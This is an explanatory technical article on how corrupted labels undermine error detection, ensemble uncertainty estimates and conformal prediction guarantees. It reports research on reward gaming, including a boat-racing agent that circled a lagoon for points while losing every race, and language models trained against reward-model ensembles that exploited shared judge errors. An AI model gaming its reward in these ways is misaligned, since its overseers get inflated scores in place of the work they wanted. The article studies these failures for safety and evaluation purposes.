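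Corrupted records can also lead a developer to choose the worse model. In the 5% group, a model that correctly answered 1 would match only 10% of the records. Its accuracy against all the records would be 90.75%, four points below that of the model that gets the whole group wrong. A developer can use noisy validation labels to pick a model if the noise is class-dependent, the input determines the true label, and each class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that, under these conditions, the classifier that is most accurate on the noisy distribution is also the most accurate on the true one.

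More data of the same kind would not help. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues define a quantity called relative signal strength, which for two classes is (q − ½)/(p − ½), or zero if that is negative. It is 0.6 when the true label is certain and 20% of labels are flipped at random, and zero in the 5% group, where q and p are on opposite sides of ½. If inputs with little or no signal can make up a share ε of the distribution, every learning method has some case in which its error rate exceeds the best possible by at least ε(K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For two classes and ε = 5%, that is 2.5 percentage points, however large the dataset. The predictor in the example loses the full 5 points. Guessing at random in the affected group would reduce the loss to 2.5 points, but the learner would need to know which group was affected.

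Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also estimated how large such a region is in real data. They took the version of the earlier crowd-sourced photograph labels in which 40% are wrong, and trained one linear classifier on these and another on clean labels. The comparison suggested that the best answers under the two sets of labels differ on at most 4% of inputs. They call this a conjecture, and it relies on having clean labels and on the probabilities the two classifiers estimate. If it is roughly right, most of the wrong labels have little effect on the best answers, and the rest are concentrated enough to reverse them.

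### Two worlds with the same records

If the same records were accurate, 90% of the group really would have label 0. The inputs and recorded labels would be unchanged, so the predictor would be the same, but its 0.9 confidence in label 0 would be justified.

Any error detector that uses only the records is limited to the inputs, the recorded labels and what can be computed from them, including the predictor's confidence and internal activations. These data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the detector flags the same share of the group in both. A detector that flags 80% of the group catches 80% of the errors there if the records are corrupt, but if they are accurate, it rejects 80% of the group's predictions, nine in ten of which are right. No such detector can tell the two worlds apart better than chance. A larger dataset does not help, because the additional records also have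 the same distribution in both worlds.

A detector can get around this only by using information or assumptions from elsewhere. For instance, it could flag hairless cats labelled "dog" because they look more like other cats. This works if similar pictures share a true label, but the same rule would also flag a correctly labelled exception. Knowledge of where the records came from can also help. Someone who knows how hospitals treat asthmatics would be suspicious of the asthma rule.

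Random noise raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Suppose that the recorded probability of label 1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 over the inputs. The true probabilities could cover the same range with no noise, 0.125 to 0.875 with a flip rate of 10%, or 0 to 1 with a flip rate of 20%. An answer given with 0.8 confidence could therefore be right 80% of the time or always. *Dual T* (2020) notes that noisy data alone cannot identify the noise matrix without some knowledge of the clean labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the set of all matrices that fit, each of which implies different true probabilities.

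A flip rate of 80% fits these records equally well if every best answer is reversed. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that K classes allow up to K! such relabellings (3,628,800 for ten classes) unless we assume that each true class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other. That assumption is usually reasonable for a class as a whole, but it is false in the 5% group.

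### Agents that learn from corrupted rewards

A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but it lost every race.

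In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an optimal agent that knows which environment it is in. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

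The proof pairs each world with a mirrored one. If the true rewards in the first are R(s), those in the second are 1 − R(s), and a corruption function cancels the difference so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its total true rewards in the two add up to the number of steps, t. For example, an agent that collects 70 units of true reward over 100 steps in one world collects 30 in the other.

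Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any agent could get in the original world. The highest total in the mirrored world is then t − m. The agent's regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible agent, so one of the two regrets must be at least half of this. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

Allowing every possible corruption is a very weak assumption, so Everitt and colleagues also studied easier settings in which only a few states are corrupt, many states have high rewards, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. They constructed a case with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward still does almost as badly as possible. Even a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward does this badly, because it cannot learn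 which states are corrupt. With 100 states at risk, the average regret per step in this worst case is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

They propose two solutions. One is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, for instance by having a supervisor evaluate it back in the laboratory. Suppose observations from at most q states are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if each one is observable either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q states, a majority vote must be right because at most q of the votes are wrong. This works for faulty sensors whose errors depend on where the agent is, but it may not work for a supervisor with a consistent misconception, who gives the same wrong evaluation from every state.

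The other is quantilisation, where the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. The agent may still land on a corrupt state, but this is unlikely if such states are rare and good ones are common. In the easier setting, if 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06.

In a small grid world with one corrupt square and four good ones, a standard Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of only 0.01. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With a single good square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38.

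Quantilisation has no direct counterpart for a classifier, because a classifier cannot choose its inputs. If a patient from the 5% group arrives, it has to answer or abstain. A classifier can still learn from other viewpoints, through trusted labels and independent annotators.

### Assumptions that identify the truth

If the noise matrix is known and invertible, one can recover the true label probabilities from the recorded ones. One can also correct the loss during training, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) describes. If both labels flip at the same rate e, the corrected loss is ((1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the other label) / (1 − 2e). Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label.

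Designers sometimes know the matrix exactly because they created the noise. In local differential privacy, people randomise their own data before sending them, so the recipient cannot be sure of the originals. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) applies this method to calibration data.

In other cases the matrix has to be estimated, and heavy noise magnifies any error. When 40% of labels are flipped, inverting the matrix means dividing by 0.2, so an error of 0.02 in the probability of the recorded label becomes an error of 0.10 in the probability of the true label. A matrix that is correct on average can also be wrong for a particular group. Suppose that half of all inputs in the earlier example have true label 1. The wrong labels in the 5% group then give that class an average flip rate of 9%. Correcting for this rate raises the group's probability of label 1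 only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the predictor still answers 0, with 0.89 confidence. On other inputs, the same correction turns 0.95 into 1.04. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a single matrix does not describe these data.

An **anchor point** is an input that certainly belongs to a particular class. If a picture is certainly a cat and similar pictures have the label "cat" 80% of the time, the flip rate for cats must be 20%. In the earlier example with recorded probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, one anchor point for each class would show that the flip rate is 20%, assuming it is the same for all inputs.

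Penso notes that one usually cannot assume anchor points are available. In the pneumonia data, for example, there may be no chart for which survival is certain. A common way to find anchors, if they exist, is to take the inputs that a classifier trained on the noisy labels is most confident about. If 98% of the records in the 5% group had label 0, this method could choose the group's inputs as anchors for class 0, although their true label is 1. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) replaces anchors with other conditions that must also hold.

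**Trusted labels.** Developers can estimate the noise matrix from trusted labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues do this in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018). They train a classifier on the noisy labels, run it on the trusted examples of each class and average its outputs for that class. If the average output on trusted cats is 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", those numbers become the matrix's row for cats. They then train a second network, multiplying its outputs by the estimated matrix before comparing them with the noisy labels, so that the outputs before multiplication estimate the true label.

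The estimate depends on having enough trusted examples of every class and a good first classifier. It also assumes that, given the input, the recorded label carries no further information about the true one. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this reasonable because annotators usually do not have access to the true label. But the estimate is still a single matrix for all inputs, so it has the weakness just described. They also train directly on the trusted examples, which can correct for some variation between inputs.

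Trusted labels can also distinguish the two worlds directly. In the 5% group, three trusted labels would all be 1 if the records were corrupt, but only one time in a thousand if the records were accurate. It is hard, however, to know which inputs to check. A random check of 100 inputs would include about five from the group, but if the group made up only 0.5% of inputs, the check would miss it 61% of the time. Checkers who shared the original annotators' misconception would not reveal the problem however many labels they checked.

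**Independent sources.** If several people label the same input and their errors are independent given the true label, three labels per input are enough to identify the flip rates, but two are not. *InstanT* (2023) gives the proof. With two classes, each input has three unknowns: the probability of the true label and the two flip rates. Two equally reliable annotators provide only two equations, one from how often each gives label 1 and one from how often both do. A third annotator provides the third equation needed, from how often all three give label 1.

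This fails when annotators make the same mistakes for the same reason, such as a misleading instruction or a diagnosis copied from an earlier chart, because their agreement then looks like confirmation. Even if their mistakes are independent, one has to assume that the annotators are right more often than wrong on that particular kind of input. Suppose three annotators each independently give label 0 to 90% of the inputs in the group. Their labels look the same whether the true label is always 0 and each is wrong 10% of the time, or it is always 1 and each is wrong 90% of the time.

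## Theory and simulation: ensembles and bias that all members share

Agreement among models can mislead, just as it can among annotators, because models trained on the same corrupted records can arrive at the same wrong answer. This is a problem for the common practice of measuring epistemic uncertainty by training several models and seeing how much their predictions differ. The practice relies on predictions agreeing when the models have enough evidence and differing when they don't.

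### How disagreement becomes an uncertainty estimate

The most popular version is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. To predict a number, such as a length of stay in hospital, it works as follows:

1. Build a network with two outputs for each input, a predicted value μ and a variance σ² for the noise around it.
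2. Make M copies (five by default) with different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole dataset, in a different random order, to minimise ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ², where y is the recorded value.
4. For a new input, average the M values of μ to get the prediction, and compute its variance:

total variance = average of the σ² values + variance of the μ values

Users read the first term, the average noise variance, as aleatoric uncertainty and the second, the disagreement between members, as epistemic uncertainty. If two members predict 9 and 11, each with a noise variance of 4, the ensemble's prediction is 10 and its total variance is 4 + 1 = 5.

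Each member of a classifier ensemble outputs probabilities, which the ensemble averages. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the members. If two members give label 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. It is zero if both give 0.9 or both give 0.5.

A Bayesian neural network gets its set of predictions by drawing several sets of weights from the posterior, which is a prior distribution over the weights updated on the training data. The rest of the calculation is the same. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so practitioners approximate it. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the single best set of weights, variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for a close match, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples step by step. Monte Carlo dropout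 is another approximation.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose that each member's prediction is the truth plus b + uₘ. The shared error b is the same for every member. The individual errors uₘ are independent and average zero, with standard deviation s. Then:

mean squared error of the average = b² + s² / M

expected variance among the members = s²

The shared error is missing from the second line because adding the same number to every prediction leaves the differences between them unchanged.

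If ten ensemble members share an error of 3 and each has an individual standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared error of their average is 9 + 0.25/10 = 9.025. The average is therefore typically off by about 3, while the members differ by only about 0.5. Someone who took this spread as the only source of error would expect the average to be within about 0.3 of the truth.

| | Shared error | Members | Mean squared error of average | Spread among members |
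|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original ensemble** | 3 | 10 | 9.025 | 0.5 |
| **Ten times as many members** | 3 | 100 | 9.0025 | 0.5 |
| **Four times as much data** | 3 | 10 | 9.00625 | 0.25 |

The last row assumes that the individual variance falls in proportion to the amount of data and that the shared error does not fall at all. Whether that is realistic depends on the cause of the shared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that more data tends to reduce each network's bias, while ensembling reduces variance. The claim about bias holds if the bias comes from having too few examples. If the records are consistently wrong, new records of the same kind repeat the error, and the members just agree more closely. In the 5% group described earlier, every member would learn to answer 0 with 0.9 confidence.

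The errors that ensemble members share depend on what varies between them. If they all train on one dataset, they share any chance patterns in that sample. Training each on a random resample makes some of these patterns differ between members, but a systematic error appears in every resample at about the same rate. Resampling also leaves each network with only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made performance worse.

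### Simulations with a known truth

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave out bias. They tested this on artificial data where they knew the true curve:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴

At low values of x, the curve swings rapidly and there is almost no noise. At high values, the curve is smooth but the noise is large. A good method should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty at low x and high aleatoric uncertainty at high x. A deep ensemble instead reported low epistemic uncertainty and far too much noise at low x, where its networks missed the true curve.

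The training loss explains the excess noise. For a fixed prediction, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared gap between the prediction and the recorded values. If those values are correct apart from random noise, this gives:

estimated noise variance = true noise variance + bias²

With a true noise variance of 1 and a bias of 3, the estimate is 10.

With 100 training points, the deep ensemble's average bias was 0.147 and its epistemic variance was 0.007, a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 500 points, the bias fell to 0.100 and the standard deviation to about 0.06, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was still too low to reflect its bias. Monte Carlo dropout showed the same pattern at both sizes.

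Other methods made the opposite error. With 100 points, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an epistemic variance of 2.1 and the Laplace approximation gave 4.2, although both had a bias below 0.2. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the curve. For both kinds of error, the estimate was a poor guide to the size of the bias.

The deep ensemble also missed much of the variance. To get a reference value, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 separate datasets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 points per dataset, these 200 networks' predictions had an average variance of 0.041, about six times the ensemble's estimate. An ensemble trained on one dataset mostly measures the effect of random starting weights and leaves out how much the predictions would change with a different sample.

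The same comparison on records of New York taxi trips used 500 networks trained on 100 separate parts of the data. The average variance of the predictions was 0.0129, of which the deep ensemble reported 0.0083. Its noise estimate was almost the same as the reference value (0.1222 against 0.1218), though the gap was larger where the bias was larger. The reference came from similar networks trained on all the data, so it would include any bias they had in common. The simulation is better evidence on bias because its true curve is known.

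In the simulation, the bias did not appear in the epistemic term but still increased the total variance, so an operator watching the total would have had some warning. Corrupted labels can remove that warning too. If every recorded value for some group is 3 too high, a flexible network learns the recorded average, and its predictions differ from the records only by ordinary noise. The estimated noise variance is then 1 instead of 10, and the members agree, so both the noise term and the epistemic term are low.

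Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or domain expertise. If the labels are corrupted, the held-out data must come from a different source.

Disagreement can also vanish while real uncertainty remains. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example in which the true probability of an outcome is equally likely to be, say, 0.1 or 0.9. Ideally, half the members would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, for a disagreement of 0.368. But predicting 0.5 minimises the expected log loss, so every member converges to 0.5 in training and the disagreement goes to zero, however many members there are. An operator would at least see the low confidence here, unlike in the 5% group.

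### Models that cannot fit the truth

Shared error can also come from the type of model. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Suppose the true curve is y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and every member is a straight line. The best line is flat at ⅓, so at x = 0 the prediction is too high by ⅓. With more data, all the members approach this line and their disagreement approaches zero.

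Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, point out that ensemble members usually come from one class of models, so their disagreement does not reflect the error of the class itself. Their example is a car approaching a fork in the road. A model that assumes a single bell-shaped distribution of steering directions predicts the average of left and right, which sends the car between the lanes.

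Bayesian methods have the same weakness. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gradually selects the best one. If none is true, the posterior can still settle on one of them, which *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) calls "confidently wrong". *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) found that misspecified models capture noise poorly and give unreliable estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) argues that Bayesian averaging is not the best way to predict when the models are misspecified, and that an ensemble needs diverse members to generalise well.

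A more flexible class of models can reduce misspecification, but Kato and colleagues point out that it also makes the best model harder to find, which increases variance. If the labels are systematically wrong, a more flexible model fits the wrong curve more closely. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found, in a physics application, that ensembling did not remove the bias of networks that were too simple and that averaging did not reduce the effect of noise in training labels that all the members shared.

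### Reward models

Shared errors matter more when a process selects for them. A reward model is trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and gives each new answer a score. Developers then use the scores to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model further. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, this process produces more answers of that kind, which is known as reward hacking.

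In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed early on that ensembles reduce this problem without eliminating it. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds and different samples of general text. They then fine-tuned each into five reward models, using the same judgements but different seeds. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time on the two tasks with preference data.

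The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. On a summarisation task, they used the ensembles and single reward models to choose among candidate summaries, and a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the language model's ordinary output. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of these comparisons on average for single reward models, 87.3% for the same-run ensemble and 90% for the different-run ensemble. The larger model was trained on the same judgements as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those judgements also favoured the ensembles, but its evaluations showed more reward hacking when the ensembles were used for further training.

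Even in the different-run ensembles, the members shared errors. A chat assistant trained against one of these ensembles gave about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All the members rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors. Many of the resulting answers were unlike the training data, so the experiment is better evidence about shared errors in general than about errors on familiar inputs.

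Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, provide a theory for this. They apply the split between shared and individual error to a panel of judges, meaning reward models or language models that score answers. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average over J judges has variance:

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 0.625σ², but no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ².

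They also bound how much the winning answer's score overstates its quality when a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers. Leaving aside errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K) if the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, where v is the variance of the judges' average error. For K = 32 and σ = 1, the bound is 2.63 with one judge and 2.08 with four judges correlated at 0.5, and it stays above 1.86 however many such judges are added. The bound also rises with K.

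Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be identified from the scores alone. Suppose every judge gives one answer a 7 and another a 5. The true qualities could be 7 and 5, or they could be 5 and 7, with a shared error of +2 on the first answer and −2 on the second. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. As with two worlds that have identical records, telling the cases apart requires an outside measure of quality.

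That measure must also be accurate. If the reference contains random errors, subtracting it from every judge's score makes those errors look like an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect by using two references whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Such references may be hard to find in practice. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned references on open-ended prompts, the rankings had a correlation of −0.21.

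### What ensembles improve

Ensembles are still useful because they reduce individual error, and disagreement can identify the inputs where that error is large. In the original tests, deep ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout and gave well-calibrated predictions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their error in situations like those in the training data, but only 0.027 in situations produced by random actions. Disagreement was more useful on familiar inputs, though these models learned from observed outcomes, not from labels that could be wrong.

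Afrin and Shihab also found a benefit on maths problems, where they could check the answers. A panel of five judges chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overstated the quality of its choices less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not reliably better than a plain average. Perfect selection would have given 36.7%, so the panel missed most of the correct answers available.

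The choice of uncertainty method may matter less than the starting model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared dropout, a Bayesian method and two kinds of ensemble on reward models, and found that none was consistently best. Model size and initialisation had the largest effects. In some of the ensembles, the members are small additions to one frozen language model, so they all lack any information that it fails to represent.

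### Making errors less shared

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models as judges and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. The study counted errors against the recorded labels, so the judges may have been right on some of those items.

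Using different families of models helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges to check product data for online shops. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The panel did better than any single judge but was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.9 independent ones.

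For corrupted records, the most useful way for ensemble members to differ is in the source of their labels. Suppose that in the ten-member example, five members train on records that are 3 too high and five on accurate records from another hospital. The average error falls from 3 to 1.5, and the standard deviation among the members rises from 0.5 to about 1.6. Part of the error is no longer shared by all members, so their disagreement can reveal it, although it doesn't show which hospital is right. Splitting one hospital's records between the members would not have this effect.

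A shared error that stays constant can also cancel out when estimates are compared. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied programs that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. It found that 58% of the variance in their errors was shared, and that 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. Disagreement was better at identifying invalid estimates for comparisons between countries than for absolute levels, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

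The researchers also used real answers from some countries to estimate the shared error and subtract it in others. Estimating the bias on each question from seven countries reduced the average error in the other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. As a check, they subtracted biases from unrelated questions instead, and the error rose to 0.246.

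## Theory and tests: prediction sets with guarantees when labels are wrong

A predictor can also express uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the label with a probability the user specifies, such as 90%. Unlike disagreement in an ensemble, these sets have a mathematical guarantee that holds for any predictor, however inaccurate. But the guarantee applies to labels like those used to choose the sets, so if those labels are wrong, it may not hold for the true labels.

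### The split conformal algorithm

The most common version is split conformal prediction. For a trained classifier, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that play no part in training. This is the calibration set.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the classifier's probability for y.
3. Compute the score of each calibration example with its recorded label, and sort the scores.
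4. For a target coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to a whole number k. The k-th smallest score is the threshold q.
5. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, each set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A picture with probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}, and one with 0.97 for "cat" gets {cat}. A small set indicates high confidence, so a confident error is a small set that leaves out the true label.

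The set is guaranteed to contain the new input's label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds if they are independent draws from one distribution. Under exchangeability, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is one of the 90 smallest 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one needs larger sets to meet it.

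The sets therefore cover the true label at the target rate even when the classifier learned from corrupted records, as long as the calibration labels are correct. Wrong calibration labels break this guarantee, because the calibration examples no longer come from the same distribution as a new input with its true label.

### An average over all inputs

The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so some groups can have much lower coverage than others. If a group making up 5% of inputs is never covered and the rest are covered 95% of the time, overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, which meets a 90% target.

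This happens in the earlier example of a 5% group whose records are 98% wrong, where the classifier's confidence is 0.98 in the group and 0.95 elsewhere. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold is 0.05, so every set contains only the predicted label, and every set in the group is wrong. Correcting all the calibration labels would not change the sets, because 90.25% of the scores would be 0.05 and the threshold would stay there.

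A stronger guarantee, called label-conditional coverage, holds for each true class separately. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) describes how to achieve this by computing a separate threshold for each class from the calibration examples with that label. This protects a rare class if the labels are right, but it does not protect a group within a class. Each class also needs enough calibration examples.

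### Two outcomes with 8% wrong labels

Suppose 8% of the calibration labels are wrong and the target coverage is 90%. Calibration makes the prediction sets cover 90% of the recorded labels, but their coverage of the true labels depends on whether the sets contain the wrong labels.

If the errors are random and the sets never contain a wrong label, all the covered records must come from the 92% with correct labels. The sets must therefore cover 0.90 / 0.92 = 97.8% of those records. Since the errors are random, the sets also contain the true label for 97.8% of the mislabelled inputs, and so for 97.8% of all inputs.

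If the predictor has learned the errors in the recorded labels, its prediction sets may contain every wrong label and miss the true one. When 8% of the recorded labels are wrong, sets that contain the recorded label on 90% of inputs would then contain the true label on only 82%.

| | Share of inputs | Recorded label covered | True label covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random errors:** right records | 92% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
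| **Random errors:** wrong records | 8% | 0% | 97.8% |
| **Random errors:** all inputs | 100% | 90% | 97.8% |
| **Learned errors:** right records | 92% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| **Learned errors:** wrong records | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| **Learned errors:** all inputs | 100% | 90% | 82% |

A developer who tests the sets on more records of the same kind will measure 90% coverage either way.

Sets that cover 90% of the recorded labels here must cover at least 82% of the true labels, because the two differ on only 8% of inputs. A developer who knew the 8% figure could aim to cover 98% of recorded labels and be sure of covering at least 90% of true ones. But if the errors are random, this makes the sets much larger. Even sets that covered every correct recorded label would also have to contain three-quarters of the wrong ones to reach 98%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over many classes, each set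 would have to contain about three-quarters of the classes.

### Does noise raise or lower coverage?

*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) argues that noise usually raises coverage, and that "a user should feel safe deploying conformal prediction even with noisy labels". A random wrong label usually fits its input badly, so it adds a high score to the calibration set, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger. The paper proves that coverage of the truth stays at or above the target when some labels are replaced by a class drawn at random, provided the classifier ranks the classes in the same order as their recorded probabilities. The proof uses an adaptive score, which adds up the probabilities of all classes at least as likely as the given label.

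They also tested the claim on 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They treated the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on the label of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority on about 5% of the images. With a 90% target, the sets covered the majority label about 93% of the time. If the sets had never contained the annotator's mistakes, coverage would have been 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7%, so the network probably scored some of the mistakes as plausible too. But it was trained on clean labels, so it could not have learned the annotator's errors.

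In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues corrupted 5% of the labels in both the training and calibration data. Random flips raised coverage to about 94%, and confusing similar classes had much the same effect. But relabelling the rarest classes as the most common one lowered coverage below 90%. The paper attributes failures mostly to adversarial or pathological noise, yet it also describes this pattern as not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may mark the few abnormal cases as normal, so operators there have less reason to expect coverage to hold.

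Their experiments on predicting numbers, where the prediction set is an interval, show more directly how much coverage depends on what the predictor has learned. Noise that always pushed the recorded values upwards lowered coverage when it was in both the training and calibration data, but coverage did not fall short when only the calibration data had this noise. Noise that pulled values towards the average made the intervals too narrow even with clean training data, because the recorded values varied less than the true ones.

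Sesia and colleagues derived bounds that make no assumption about how the labels went wrong. For cats, they define a coverage inflation factor:

Δ = share of true cats whose sets contain "cat" − share of recorded cats whose sets contain "cat"

Both shares use the threshold that calibration produces for cats. Coverage for true cats is then at least 1 − α plus the expected value of Δ, and with many calibration examples it is close to that value. Δ can be positive or negative, as two examples with a 90% target show:

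- Annotators mark some randomly chosen dogs as cats, so that 10% of recorded cats are dogs. If the sets contain "cat" for 96% of the real cats and 36% of the dogs, they cover 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90% of recorded cats. Δ is +6 points, and coverage for true cats is 96%.
- Annotators mark all hairless cats, which are 10% of cats, as dogs, and the classifier learns to do the same. The recorded cats are now all ordinary cats, and the sets cover 90% of them. If the sets for hairless cats never contain "cat", coverage for true cats is 0.9 × 90% = 81%, and Δ is −9 points.

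Sesia and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative under two conditions. First, the label errors must depend only on the true class, which is not the case for the hairless cats. Second, the classifier must tend to give each class better scores on its own members than on others, and they point out that it is unclear how to check this in practice.

*Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) also starts from the premise that corrupted labels invalidate the usual guarantee. It proposes to restore the guarantee by re-weighting or imputing the data, using extra information about the training examples.

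### Correcting the threshold

If the noise is random and its rate is known, a developer can estimate coverage of the truth from noisy calibration labels. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, consider noise that replaces a share ε of labels with a class drawn at random. For any candidate threshold:

recorded coverage = (1 − ε) × true coverage + ε × random coverage

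Random coverage is the chance that the set contains a randomly drawn class, which equals the average set size divided by the number of classes. Solving for true coverage gives:

true coverage = (recorded coverage − ε × random coverage) / (1 − ε)

Suppose that there are 100 classes and 20% of labels are replaced. A candidate threshold gives prediction sets that contain five classes on average and cover 73% of the recorded labels. The estimated coverage of the true labels is (0.73 − 0.2 × 0.05) / 0.8 = 90%. A developer who wants to cover 90% of the true labels would therefore choose this threshold, even though the sets miss 27% of the recorded ones.

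Without the correction, the sets must cover 90% of the recorded labels. If 20% of those labels are random, the sets have to contain about half of the random ones even if they always contain the true label, because the same equation gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The sets must therefore contain about half of all the classes.

Tests on four image datasets confirm this. Penso and colleagues used publicly available networks, so the noise they added affected only calibration. The table gives average set sizes for a 90% target and 20% noise, using the simple score.

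| Dataset | Classes | Clean labels | Noisy, no correction | Corrected, no safety margin | Corrected, margin of Sesia and colleagues | Corrected, margin of Penso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 10 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| **CIFAR-100** | 100 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 2.0 | 100 | 2.5 |
| **TinyImageNet** | 200 | 3.8 | 98.3 | 3.5 | 200 | 7.0 |
| **ImageNet** | 1,000 | 3.6 | 501.3 | 3.6 | 1,000 | 4.8 |

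Without correction, coverage was at least 99.8% on every dataset, but high coverage is of little use when the prediction sets are large. For example, a doctor learns very little from a list of 500 possible diagnoses, even if the list is certain to include the right one.

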